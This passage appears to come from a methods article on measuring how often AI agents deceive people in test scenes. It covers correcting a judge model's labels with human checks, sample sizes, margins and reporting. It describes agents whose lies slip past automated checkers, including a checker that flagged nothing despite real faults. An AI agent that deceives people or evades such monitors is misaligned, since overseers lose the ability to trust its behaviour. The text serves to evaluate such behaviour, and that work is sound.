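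For the first agent, the last step should give about 0.193 × 0.209 + 0.807 × 0.012 = 0.05. The margin of error for this estimate is about 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.4 for 1,000 scenes drawn without regard to the model's labels. The agent's corrected score would be 50, with an interval from about 39 to 64. Each agent has its own sample, so the calculation doesn't assume that the two have the same error rates.

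The first agent deceives someone in 500 of its 10,000 scenes, and the model misses 97 of these. Someone who checks only the scenes the model marked as deceptive can remove the false alarms but won't find those 97. The loss could be much larger for an agent whose lies are harder to spot. *Catching One in Five* (2026), about automatic checks on AI agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which the checker flagged nothing although there were real faults, and no formula can recover a true rate from zero flags.

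Estimating how often a model makes mistakes requires a random sample of scenes, because scenes chosen for being difficult or interesting can give a misleading rate. In Crayton's study, 67% of the scorer's positive labels under the neutral prompt were correct in a sample weighted towards hard cases, compared with 96% in a balanced sample. Hard cases are still useful for finding out what kinds of mistakes a model makes.

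**How many rare cases are enough.** Precision depends mostly on how many true cases the sample contains. The table assumes a simple random sample.

| True cases in the sample | Scenes to read at a 5% base rate | Scenes to read at a 1% base rate | Margin on a 5% rate | Margin on a recall of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 500 | 2,500 | ±1.9 points | ±16 points |
| 50 | 1,000 | 5,000 | ±1.4 points | ±11 points |
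| 100 | 2,000 | 10,000 | ±1.0 point | ±8 points |
| 200 | 4,000 | 20,000 | ±0.7 points | ±6 points |

About 100 true cases is a reasonable target for a study that reports recall. Sampling marked and unmarked scenes separately reduces the reading needed to estimate the rate, but it helps less with recall, because 500 unmarked scenes would contain only about six missed deceptions. With so few, the researcher should use an interval designed for small counts or read more unmarked scenes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a method for allocating a limited number of human labels to get the narrowest interval.

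All these methods move the result towards the human labels, whether or not those labels are right. At the error rates that Skorski and Landowska estimate for the average annotator (52.7% misses and 10.1% false alarms), one person would report deception in 12.0% of the first agent's scenes and 13.8% of the second's, for a score of 87, which is no better than the model's 86. The people in the check therefore need a precise definition of deception and enough time to read each scene carefully. They should record their first answers before discussing the cases on which they disagree.

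A study that compares agents using a model's labels should report, for each agent, how many scenes the model marked and left unmarked, how many scenes from each group people read, and how many of those they judged deceptive. Readers can use these counts to recalculate the raw and corrected rates and their intervals, which the study should also report. It should give the exact model version and prompt, and the agreement among the annotators. It should also list every model and prompt the researchers tried and say whether the ranking of the agents changed. If the interval for the difference between two agents includes zero, the study should not rank one above the other.
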